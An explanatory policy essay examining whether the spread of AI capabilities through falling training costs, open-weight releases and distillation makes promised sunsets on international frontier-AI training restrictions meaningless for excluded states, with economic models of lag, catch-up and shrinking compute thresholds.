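# Whether the spread of AI capabilities makes promised sunsets on AI restrictions moot

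## Promised sunsets and how diffusion could overtake them

In AI governance, a sunset is a promised date or condition at which a restriction on developing or obtaining AI ends. Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit the training of the most capable AI systems. Most of the drafts anticipate some kind of end to the limits, because permanent limits would also give up any good the technology could do. No government has signed any of them, but the United States and China have agreed to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the White House expected a first meeting by November.

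A country with good universities, a few AI laboratories and no world-leading AI company might sign such an agreement today. It would give up training at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence at a given date, in return for a promise that the limit will end in ten years. This country is an excluded state. The incumbents are the states and companies already at or near the frontier, which gain from restrictions on others. In some drafts the limit would bind the incumbents too, but they would still enter the agreement with the best models and a head start in chips and skilled people.

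The promise could fail the country in two ways. The incumbents could break it in year ten, or they could keep it when it hardly matters, because by year six training had become cheap or someone had published a model good enough for the country's purposes. The second failure would result from capability diffusion, in which a capability that leaders reached first becomes available to others. Whether diffusion makes the promise moot depends partly on how much the promise was worth to begin with.

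### Why an excluded state discounts the promise

Economists call a promise time-inconsistent when its maker gains by making it now but will gain by breaking it later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic statement of the problem, and its plainest example is the patent. A government that wants inventions promises inventors a monopoly. Once an invention exists, though, it is efficient to let everyone copy it, so a government that always did what was best from that point on would withdraw the protection. Inventors can foresee this. Similarly, a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain announces that it won't pay for levees. People build there anyway because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist. In both cases, people act on what they expect the government to want later rather than on what it announces.

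In the two-period version of the argument, a policymaker chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and everyone else chooses actions x₁ and x₂. People look ahead, so what they do in the first period depends on both policies:

x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂)

A plan made at the start accounts for the effect of the later policy, π₂, on the earlier decision, x₁. By the second period x₁ is already fixed, so a policymaker who picks the best option available then ignores that effect. In the sunset case, x₁ is the excluded state's decision to sign, and π₂ is the incumbents' decision in year ten about whether to lift the limit. The prospect of a lifted limit helps persuade the state to sign, but by year ten the state has already signed, and lifting the limit can no longer affect that decision.

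In Kydland and Prescott's model, the problem arises even though the policymaker wants exactly what society wants. It is worse here because incumbents have interests of their own. Lifting a limit brings them new competitors and perhaps better-armed rivals. They may also have honest reasons for delay, since the dangers that justified the limit may still look unsolved to them, but the excluded state will struggle to tell that judgement from an excuse. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a survey of how such agreements could end, Finke (2026) warns that some actor may spend resources on keeping the limits in place even after safe development becomes possible.

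The country's bargaining position may also weaken while it waits. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that repeatedly divide territory, where each division affects their odds of winning a later war. Neither state can commit not to demand more once it grows stronger. Even so, they never fight as long as territory can be divided finely enough and the odds change smoothly with it. They settle into a stable division if extra territory changes the odds only a little, but if it changes them a lot, a state that starts out much weaker loses nearly everything through a series of concessions.

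The same reasoning can be applied to frontier AI as to territory. A state that stops training for ten years loses engineers and experience, and possibly military power, so it may have less leverage when the restriction is due to end than it had when it signed. How much this should worry the state depends on how far AI capability shifts the balance of power, which is disputed.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a similar case, an American pledge not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. Two of the obstacles they describe also apply to a promised sunset. The first is the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a country that AI has since made far richer and stronger. The second is the type shift problem. Different people will be in office in year ten, perhaps with different aims, and even the same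 people can change their minds, so a sincere promise is weak evidence about what will happen.

Incumbents could damage their reputations by breaking their word. Finke expects this to be the main reason for great powers to comply if no signatory can switch off another's chips. But reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and he regards that as uncertain. A sensible excluded state would therefore discount the promise without dismissing it entirely.

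### Dates and conditions

The ten-year case promises a specific end date, but some of the best-known drafts have none. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes an agreement of unlimited duration. It ties the lifting of restrictions to conditions, including an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligent AI with human interests work. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from If Anyone Builds It, also has no end date but provides for a review conference every three years.

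Other proposals do name a period. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. The campaign group ControlAI wants a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, according to *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of its plan. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That is a date for the arrival of a technology, which is not quite the same as the end of a restriction. The AI Futures Project wants a deal among all the major powers to bring about the delay, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

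The word "sunset" covers both fixed dates and conditions, which give incumbents different openings for delay. When a date arrives, incumbents who want to keep the limit must do something visible, such as winning a renewal vote or publicly breaking their word. With a condition, they may only need to keep finding that it has not been met. But conditions have an advantage in accuracy. Finke rates a fixed date high on verifiability and low on accuracy, because anyone can see that ten years have passed, but that doesn't show whether the danger has passed.

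### The vocabulary of diffusion

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference is running the model after training, for instance to answer a question. A limit on large training runs does not restrict inference, so a state barred from training a powerful model might still run one if it can obtain a copy.

Open-weight models are the easiest to obtain, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the spread that follows an open-weight release as irreversible, because the developer gives up all control. A follower can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation.

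Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Pilz and colleagues write it as a function that turns a compute budget b into performance p:

p = f(b)

As methods improve, the same b yields a higher p. Cheaper chips help as well, by lowering the price of b.

This improvement has two effects. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and the performance that a given budget buys rises, which they call the performance effect. A small laboratory gets an old capability for less money, while a large one that keeps its spending constant gets a new capability. Much of the disagreement about sunsets is over which effect matters more to an excluded state.

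Lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. If the leader gets there in January and the follower in August, the lag is seven months. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped advancing today. A follower that has just lost its supply of chips may have a short lag on its latest model but a long catch-up time.

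### What it would mean for a sunset to be moot

The claim that diffusion will make a promised sunset moot could mean any of three things, and some of them could be true even if others are false.

The claim could mean that an excluded state gets access to AI capabilities before the restrictions are due to end. Suppose a state agrees to a ten-year restriction and, in year six, downloads a model that can do everything frontier models could do when it signed. If it wanted that level of capability for its hospitals or its tax office, it has it four years early. But it is still six years behind the leaders, which matters if its goal was to match them.

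Or the claim could be that the promise adds nothing to what the state would get by refusing to sign, which is its outside option. Some arithmetic helps here. Let V be the value to the state, in year ten, of freedom to train whatever it can. Let D be the value of what diffusion will have brought it by then under the limit, and q the chance that the incumbents keep their word. If they keep it, the state has V. If they break it, the state still has D. The promise therefore adds

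q(V − D)

to what the state would have had. Suppose V is 100 and q is 0.4. With no diffusion at all, the promise is worth 40. If diffusion supplies 70 of the 100, it is worth 12. The figures are invented, but they show how doubts about the incumbents' word and expectations of diffusion multiply each other.

The formula also shows that a promised sunset can be worthless to a state even without early access. If a state is too poor to use its freedom in year ten, its V is no higher than its D, so the sunset brings it nothing even if D is tiny. The calculation also assumes that a state which refuses to sign enjoys the same diffusion as one that signs, which need not be true. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. A state facing that penalty would fare poorly outside the agreement, so it may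 have good reason to sign however much diffusion it expects.

The remaining possibility is that the restriction stays in law but no longer binds. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose, for illustration, that a capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP on the day of signing and that better methods halve the requirement every year. After ten years, the requirement would have fallen by a factor of 1,024, to just under 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size would still need official approval under their draft, but the ban would no longer cover it, even though the incumbents had not lifted the limit and no one had broken it. The draft does allow officials to respond by lowering the threshold.

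### Three positions

There are three main answers to the question of what diffusion does to the promise.

- Access comes regardless: training costs fall and open-weight models spread until the excluded state has the capability it gave up, whether or not the incumbents ever lift the limit.
- Leaders stay ahead regardless: the improvements that make old capabilities cheap also let the largest spenders reach new ones, so diffusion only ever delivers an earlier frontier.
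- Diffusion makes leaders tighten: as capabilities spread, incumbents lower thresholds, restrict publication and put off the sunset, so the process that might have freed the excluded state prolongs its exclusion.

In the formula, D rises towards V under the first answer, and V moves further ahead of D under the second. Under the third, the incumbents' reaction lowers both D and q.

These positions differ partly on questions that can be measured, at least roughly: how fast the cost of a given capability falls, how far open-weight models trail the frontier, whether their developers will keep releasing them, and whether chips, electricity and experienced engineers spread as readily as methods do. Other disagreements are about aims and conduct. An excluded state may need only a fixed level of capability, or it may object to the gap itself, which gives the charge of "technological apartheid" its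 force. It must also guess whether incumbents who see a capability spreading will decide that the restriction has become pointless or that it was not strict enough.

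## The case that excluded states will gain access anyway

The argument that excluded states will gain access anyway rests on the difference between limiting the best AI in the world and limiting a particular thing that AI can do. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls these frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. To limit the frontier, a government can keep watching the largest and most expensive training runs. Keeping a fixed capability scarce, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, is harder because the cost of reproducing it falls sharply once someone has reached it. Toner compares this to a world in which a small nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains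 traces of uranium.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, add that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They argue that any nonproliferation regime would constantly erode because the core techniques are well known and rival states can match frontier capabilities within months. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also expect the spread of AI to become harder to control as the number of developers grows.

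Most of these writers are worried about terrorists and criminals, and Toner says explicitly that her argument does not cover frontier targets. Applying it to states under a treaty takes a further step. The Washington Free Beacon opinion piece *The Perils of Pausing AI* takes that step crudely. It dismisses an AI version of the nuclear nonproliferation treaty as too late, partly because Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites, but that is evidence about one kind of capability. A better version of the argument is that if the excluded state gives up the ability to build something as good as today's best models, it gives up a fixed capability, and the price of that capability falls every year the restriction lasts.

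### The access effect and the waiting time

The access effect is this fall in price. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They then imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual who never increase their spending. As efficiency improves, the investor reaches a new capability first, then the company, then the individual.

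How long a particular state must wait follows from three numbers. Suppose a capability costs C to train today, the state can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the cost is C/rᵗ, and the state can afford it when that equals B:

C/rᵗ = B

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

If a capability costs $1 billion and a state has $10 million, C/B is 100. The state waits about 4.2 years if costs fall threefold a year, and about 2.6 years if they fall sixfold. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, a much smaller budget adds relatively little time. At the slower rate, a state with only $1 million would wait 6.3 years, about two years longer than a state with ten times the budget. All of these waits would end well before a ten-year sunset.

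Scharre (2024) extrapolated from past trends in chips and algorithms in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He projected that a model costing $1.5 billion to train in 2026 would cost $30 million by 2029 and $2 million by 2031. He also projected that a country cut off from every improvement in chips after 2020 would have to spend over $10 billion on old hardware to match the 2026 model immediately. Better algorithms alone, he wrote, would bring this down to around $50 million by 2030.

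That last figure looks too low. Scharre assumed that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every 8.4 months, which would cut the cost about 52-fold in four years, to roughly $200 million. Reaching $50 million in that time would also require better chips. On the corrected numbers, a country with $10 million would reach the capability after about seven years, before a ten-year restriction expired. But Scharre also assumed that training on huge numbers of old chips would pose no engineering problems, so the real wait could be longer.

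### The Meek Models argument

The access effect alone would only give an excluded state capabilities that used to be at the frontier. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that the gap between cheap models and the best ones will itself close, even if the leaders keep increasing their spending exponentially.

Their model uses training loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. Loss falls with training compute C according to an empirical scaling law:

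L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Returns to compute diminish steeply, since halving the part of the loss above 1.7 takes roughly 90 times as much compute.

Gundlach and colleagues then compare two developers who both start with $1,000. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every training run forever. The leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, so the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. Writing A for the 1070, α for the 0.155 and C₀ for the compute they start with, the gap in loss after t years is

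ΔL = A(3.9ᵗ C₀)^(−α) − A(14ᵗ C₀)^(−α)

At the start the gap is zero. It widens as the leader pulls away, but both terms are shrinking towards zero, so eventually it has to narrow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the moment when it is widest:

t = ln[ln(14) / ln(3.9)] / (α ln 3.57)

The gap peaks at about 0.20 after about 3.3 years. By year ten it falls to about 0.09, even though the leader is then spending about 336,000 times as much as the meek developer. The peak does not depend on the starting budget. So a state that could pay for a frontier run on the day it signed, and never raised its budget again, would be furthest behind in year four and less than half as far behind by year ten.

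The timing depends on the scaling law. With an older estimate of the exponent, Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap peaks after about ten years, in which case a ten-year sunset would arrive just when the excluded state was furthest behind. The leader's spending could not follow the assumed path for very long, since by year twenty a single run would cost over $100 trillion. A slowdown in spending would help the follower, but they find that it makes little difference to the gap.

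A more serious objection is that loss may not measure anything a state cares about. Gundlach and colleagues reply that scores on standard tests follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the gap in scores also opens and then closes. Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, models that were cheap to run had narrowed the gap with the best ones by 2025. But when they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they call the data inconclusive. They also concede that the argument may fail for models that learn from trial and error or from synthetic data, because such models can pick up skills not found in human text.

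*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, narrows the claim considerably. It proves that cheap and expensive models converge on any measure of performance that has an upper limit. On measures without a limit they generally do not, unless performance grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute). In chess, for example, the chance of beating a human champion cannot exceed 100%, and any budget smartphone now plays well enough to do it. But an engine's strength against other engines may have no limit, so the developer with more compute can keep extending its lead. The length of task that an AI agent can complete also has no obvious limit.

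The Meek Models argument is strong where a state needs only a certain level of performance. A tax office that wants its forms read correctly will eventually find little difference between a cheap model and the best one, but an army that expects to face an opponent with a better model may still find that the difference matters.

The argument also depends on improvements reaching everyone. Leaders can keep algorithms secret, and Fogelson and colleagues accept that this could slow followers substantially. Their result still holds if followers share in some continuing exponential progress, but it then guarantees only eventual convergence, which could come much later than year ten.

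Gundlach and colleagues at MIT write that restricting total compute may not be enough to stop frontier capability from becoming ubiquitous, a conclusion that bears directly on treaties that cap training. Governments would have to monitor far more systems, or regulate data, algorithms and research breakthroughs. They describe a "governance window", a period in which a few large developers are far ahead and rules can target them alone. Fogelson and colleagues similarly expect limits on compute to delay a rival but not stop it permanently, at least for capabilities with a ceiling.

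### Downloading a model instead of training one

An excluded state may never need to train a model, because its training budget stops mattering once a developer elsewhere publishes the weights of one that is good enough.

Falling costs make it more likely that excluded states will gain access. As a capability gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to train a model that has it, and Scharre points out that this raises the odds that one of them will release it openly. The forum post *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* makes the same point about theft. A trained model fits on a high-end thumb drive, and every additional company that builds one is another place to steal it from.

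*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how these routes combine. Withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable one, and a determined state can train its own, distil someone else's, steal the weights or wait for a foreign release. Commey assumes that each route has a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time, and that these rates add. Suppose that training alone would take a state four years on average, distillation alone four, and waiting for a foreign release two. The combined rate is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1 per year, so the state waits one year on average, half as long as its fastest route would take alone.

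Running a downloaded model still requires hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to release the full weights that month. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Even at one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a single AI chip has. Commey notes that access to a model of this size begins only when a user has the hardware as well as the file. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that the vast majority of nations cannot host frontier models, let alone train them. Still, running a model takes far less hardware than training one, and the cost of running a model of a given capability is falling.

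Kimi K3 was not quite at the frontier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Woodward and Rogoyski nevertheless recommend open weights as a hedge for countries without a frontier developer. Such a country can keep using a model it has downloaded even if it loses access to hosted ones. Hosted access can end overnight, as it did in June 2026, when an American export directive led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models worldwide.

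### What follows for a sunset

If this view is right, the excluded state has little reason to care whether the incumbents will keep their word. If the state wants only the level of capability it gave up, D in the formula q(V − D) rises until it equals V, and the promise is worth nothing even if q is 1. The spread of capabilities would also weaken an agreement with no sunset. Pilz and colleagues expect that during a long pause in AI development, more and more actors would become able to build the models the pause was meant to prevent, unless governments coordinated globally and monitored compute closely. They doubt that even these measures would give full control.

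A cap on operations is harder to wait out than a high price, because only better algorithms, not cheaper chips, help a state stay under it. Even so, if algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year instead of twofold, a capability that initially needs a thousand times the cap would fall under it after 6.7 years rather than ten.

This depends on costs continuing to fall. The state with $10 million would wait ten years for the $1 billion capability if r dropped to about 1.6, and 17 or 18 years if it dropped to 1.3. An agreement could itself cause such a drop, since limits on frontier training may also slow the research that makes training cheaper.

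The download route depends on developers continuing to publish weights, but they could choose to stop, or publishing could become illegal. Commey's calculation assumes the routes are independent, but a treaty could close several at once.

The view also assumes that states want a fixed level of capability. If a state instead wants to match the leaders in year ten, C grows for as long as the leaders keep spending more. If the state's own budget stays the same, waiting will not enable it to afford the frontier at that time.

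## The case that leaders will stay ahead as costs fall

A state that wants to match the leaders, rather than reach a fixed level of capability, has to consider what the leaders will do with the same savings. If a better algorithm lets a ministry train last year's best model for a third of the price, it also lets the largest company get more out of the budget it already planned to spend, which is called the performance effect. Every developer benefits from this effect, but only the biggest spender can use it to reach capabilities that nobody has had before.

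Pilz and colleagues conclude that if everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, the biggest spender keeps its advantage as long as performance has no ceiling. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz imagine that by the time a small company can train a model with some dangerous capability, the large investor has already reached a more dangerous one.

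Being first can be very profitable, because models often become useful once they cross a performance threshold. A language model that cannot produce coherent sentences, for example, is no use as a chatbot. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to face little or no competition until further efficiency gains let others reach the same threshold. They also understate the leaders' advantage by assuming that budgets never grow. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023.

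### How far behind a follower stays

Suppose the leader's effective compute, meaning its spending multiplied by its efficiency, grows by a factor of k each year, and a follower always has 1/N of it. If the leader has E today, the follower has E/N. The leader passed that level L years ago, when

E / kᴸ = E / N

L = ln(N) / ln(k)

If the leader's spending grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, its effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's effective compute is then about 2.3 years behind. The lag stays the same as long as that ratio and growth rate hold, even if the cost of any particular capability falls a thousandfold in the meantime.

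Threefold is roughly the usual estimate for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the rate nearer sixfold. That would raise k to 15 and cut the lag to 1.7 years, but the leader would still have a hundred times as much compute as the follower, and more progress would happen in each year of the lag.

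The follower in this example raises its spending as fast as the leader does. If its budget stays flat while the leader's grows by a factor of g each year, the lag lengthens:

L(t) = [ln(N) + t ln(g)] / ln(k)

With the same numbers, the lag grows by about 0.45 years every year and reaches 6.8 years in year ten. The state with $10 million still gets the capability that originally cost $1 billion after 4.2 years, but in year ten it has only what the leader had shortly after year three. The lag in year ten depends on when the leader passed the level the follower reaches that year, so it would be the same if the leader's budget stopped growing after year four.

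These calculations assume that leader and follower gain efficiency at the same rate, but the follower may gain it faster or slower. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and estimated that the compute required fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. If a follower's efficiency improved 16-fold a year while the leader's effective compute grew 7.5-fold, the follower would close a hundredfold gap in about six years without spending more. But the estimate measures how fast the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls, so it gives little reason to expect the same pace from a follower that has nearly caught up and has less left to copy.

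Other evidence suggests that efficiency gains favour the leader. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the transformer that largely replaced it. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. An earlier estimate put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold at small scale. They conclude that developers with a lot of compute gained more from algorithmic progress than small developers. The models they trained had fewer than 30 million parameters, so their figures for the largest training runs are extrapolations.

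If they are right, a follower can learn a new technique on the same day as the leader and still fall further behind. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. Two developers working at those scales start with a 100,000-fold gap in compute, and once both adopt the technique, the gap in effective compute is about 364,000-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until its user has enough compute to exploit it.

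Data on released models also link frontier performance to spending. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. The best score on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test rose from 30% to 85% over the period, while the compute behind the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold. Improvements in method shared across the field had the same effect as only about a 7.5-fold increase in compute (a figure unrelated to the k above). Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed for a modest score fell 50-fold.

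Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates of compute for some proprietary models, but scaling still mattered most when they left those models out. They also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they added ten of these, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale.

### Using the lead for defence

Pilz and colleagues want leaders to use their lead time to prepare for the spread of dangerous capabilities. A company that finds its model can discover software vulnerabilities could warn governments and help fix the flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Heim and Pilz call this interval the critical period. Its length depends on who is catching up. With k at 7.5, an individual with a millionth of the leader's effective compute is 6.9 years behind, while a state with a tenth is 1.1 years behind.

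A lead in AI capabilities does not guarantee a defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxin that a slightly weaker model helped design. Cyber defence might require giving an AI system access to sensitive networks, and protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages. Companies may also have little reason to build defences unless governments pay for them.

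An excluded state may benefit from the leaders' defences if they share them. But the plan works only while the leaders stay ahead, so they have a reason to preserve their lead.

### Why cheaper AI can raise spending

The lag formula takes the growth in the leader's spending as given, but efficiency gains could change it. In an essay written after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention for its cheap training methods, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued that these gains are more likely to increase a company's spending than to make it buy less compute. Better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile, because the same outlay produces a better model. They also make AI services cheaper, so customers buy more of them.

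Whether total spending rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to AI from other things when AI becomes cheaper. If the elasticity σ is constant, halving the price of AI multiplies spending on it, relative to spending on everything else, by

2^(σ − 1)

Relative spending on AI rises by about 41% with σ at 1.5 and falls by about 29% with σ at 0.5. It rises only if σ is above 1, which makes AI what economists call a gross substitute for other goods. AI then takes a larger share of the economy as it gets cheaper.

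Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000 as prices collapsed, but then shrank as a share of GDP even though prices kept falling. Epoch AI suggests that markets became saturated, since a second mobile phone adds little to the first. It expects AI to avoid saturation for longer because AI could replace human labour. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so hardware spending would have room to grow a hundredfold if AI could do every job.

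Its main evidence is that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. This refutes the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase. Investors might have spent more because AI products sold well, and they might have spent even more without the efficiency gains. More recently, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

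Compute may not keep growing at its recent rate through 2030, according to Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), whose *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models how a slowdown would hold back AI agents. A slowdown would stop a follower with a flat budget from losing further ground in compute, but it would not close the gap. If the leader's spending levelled off and only efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's effective compute would settle 4.2 years behind.

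### What the end of a restriction would still add

Suppose export controls or a two-tier agreement hold the state's training budget at $10 million, while the leader's grows from $1 billion to $39 billion over four years and then stays there. Efficiency improves threefold a year for both. With diffusion alone, the state is 6.8 years behind in year ten. If the restriction then ends and the state can spend a hundredth of what the leader spends, about $390 million, its eventual lag falls to 4.2 years. The sunset therefore cuts the state's lag by 2.6 years, a gain it would not have got by waiting.

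In the formula q(V − D), V therefore stays well above D. If diffusion supplies 30 of the 100 that freedom is worth, and the state thinks there is a 40% chance that the incumbents will keep their word, the promise is still worth 28. Incumbents who expect to remain ahead may also be more willing to keep it, because lifting the limit would let a rival get closer but not catch up.

The example depends on the state having $390 million and the chips and engineers to use it. It also assumes a restriction that doesn't apply to the leader. Under a draft that caps everyone's training runs, the leader could not pull away by training larger models. But when the cap ended, the incumbents could probably resume large runs sooner than anyone else, so the state would no longer be restricted but would still be behind.

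### Whether the leaders' spending keeps buying an advantage

This argument holds only if additional compute keeps producing valuable improvements, which Pilz and colleagues accept may not happen. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task gains little, and followers catch up. Rapidly diminishing returns would have much the same effect even without a strict ceiling on performance.

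Under the scaling law behind the Meek Models argument, outspending a rival a hundredfold only halves the part of a model's error that training can remove. How much this helps depends on the task. Fogelson and colleagues point out that even small error rates limit how long a task an AI agent can finish. Suppose the leader's model gets 99.9% of steps right and the follower's gets 99.8%. If every step must succeed, the leader's model has an even chance of completing a task of about 690 steps, and the follower's a task of about 350. As both models improve, the gap in accuracy shrinks towards zero, but the leader's agent can still handle tasks twice as long.

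Progress at the frontier has shown little sign of stalling so far. On Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The scaling law may miss much of this progress because it describes pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

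However, the gains have not all come from larger training runs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The estimate that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5, from early 2025, is about 40 times higher. McCandlish credited many recent improvements to algorithms. This weakens the idea that a leader stays ahead by paying for the largest training run.

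Leaders may still be able to outspend followers on the research that produces better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. A follower with equally good researchers but a hundredth of the compute would make progress about an eighth as fast, unless it could learn the leader's methods. Such a lead is less secure than one built on data centres, because an excluded state can try to hire the leader's employees. Pilz and colleagues observed that advances at frontier companies spread mainly when employees changed jobs.

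## The case that diffusion leads incumbents to tighten restrictions

Incumbents who see AI capabilities spreading may respond by tightening the restriction, which the arguments so far treat as fixed. One reason is safety, since a limit written in FLOP protects less each year as algorithms improve. A separate reason is that incumbents may want to defend a lead that their rivals are closing.

### The falling threshold

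Suppose governments set a training limit T₀ because they believe that nobody can build a dangerous model below it with today's methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the limit must fall at the same rate to keep that capability out of reach:

T(t) = T₀ / rᵗ

If r is 3, the usual estimate, the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years to hold capability constant. That is less than half of 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft lets anyone train a model without approval. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, could finish a 4 × 10²¹ FLOP run in about three days.

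A higher starting limit only delays the problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a set limit. These limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At threefold progress a year, a limit of 10²⁷ would have to fall to 10²⁴ in 6.3 years.

Several proposals for limits on computing power include plans to revise them. Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the parties would review the cap at least once a year, because dangerous systems will need less computing power over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also predicts that any fixed threshold will soon become outdated, and suggests recalibrating it with broad tests of what models can do.

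Faster progress would require a limit too low for any government to enforce. If MIRI's estimate of 60-fold progress a year held for five years, the limit would fall to about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in roughly a second.

A limit on results would avoid the repeated cuts. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in response, and warns that such a limit has drawbacks. Governments using a loss limit would still have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips as those groups became able to reach the forbidden level.

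### How MIRI uses the arithmetic

Scher and colleagues apply the threefold trend mainly to monitoring. Each year, inspectors would have to watch clusters of chips a third the size of the smallest they watched the year before, just to stay as sure of what anyone could build. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could monitor those, and think doing so would be wrong.

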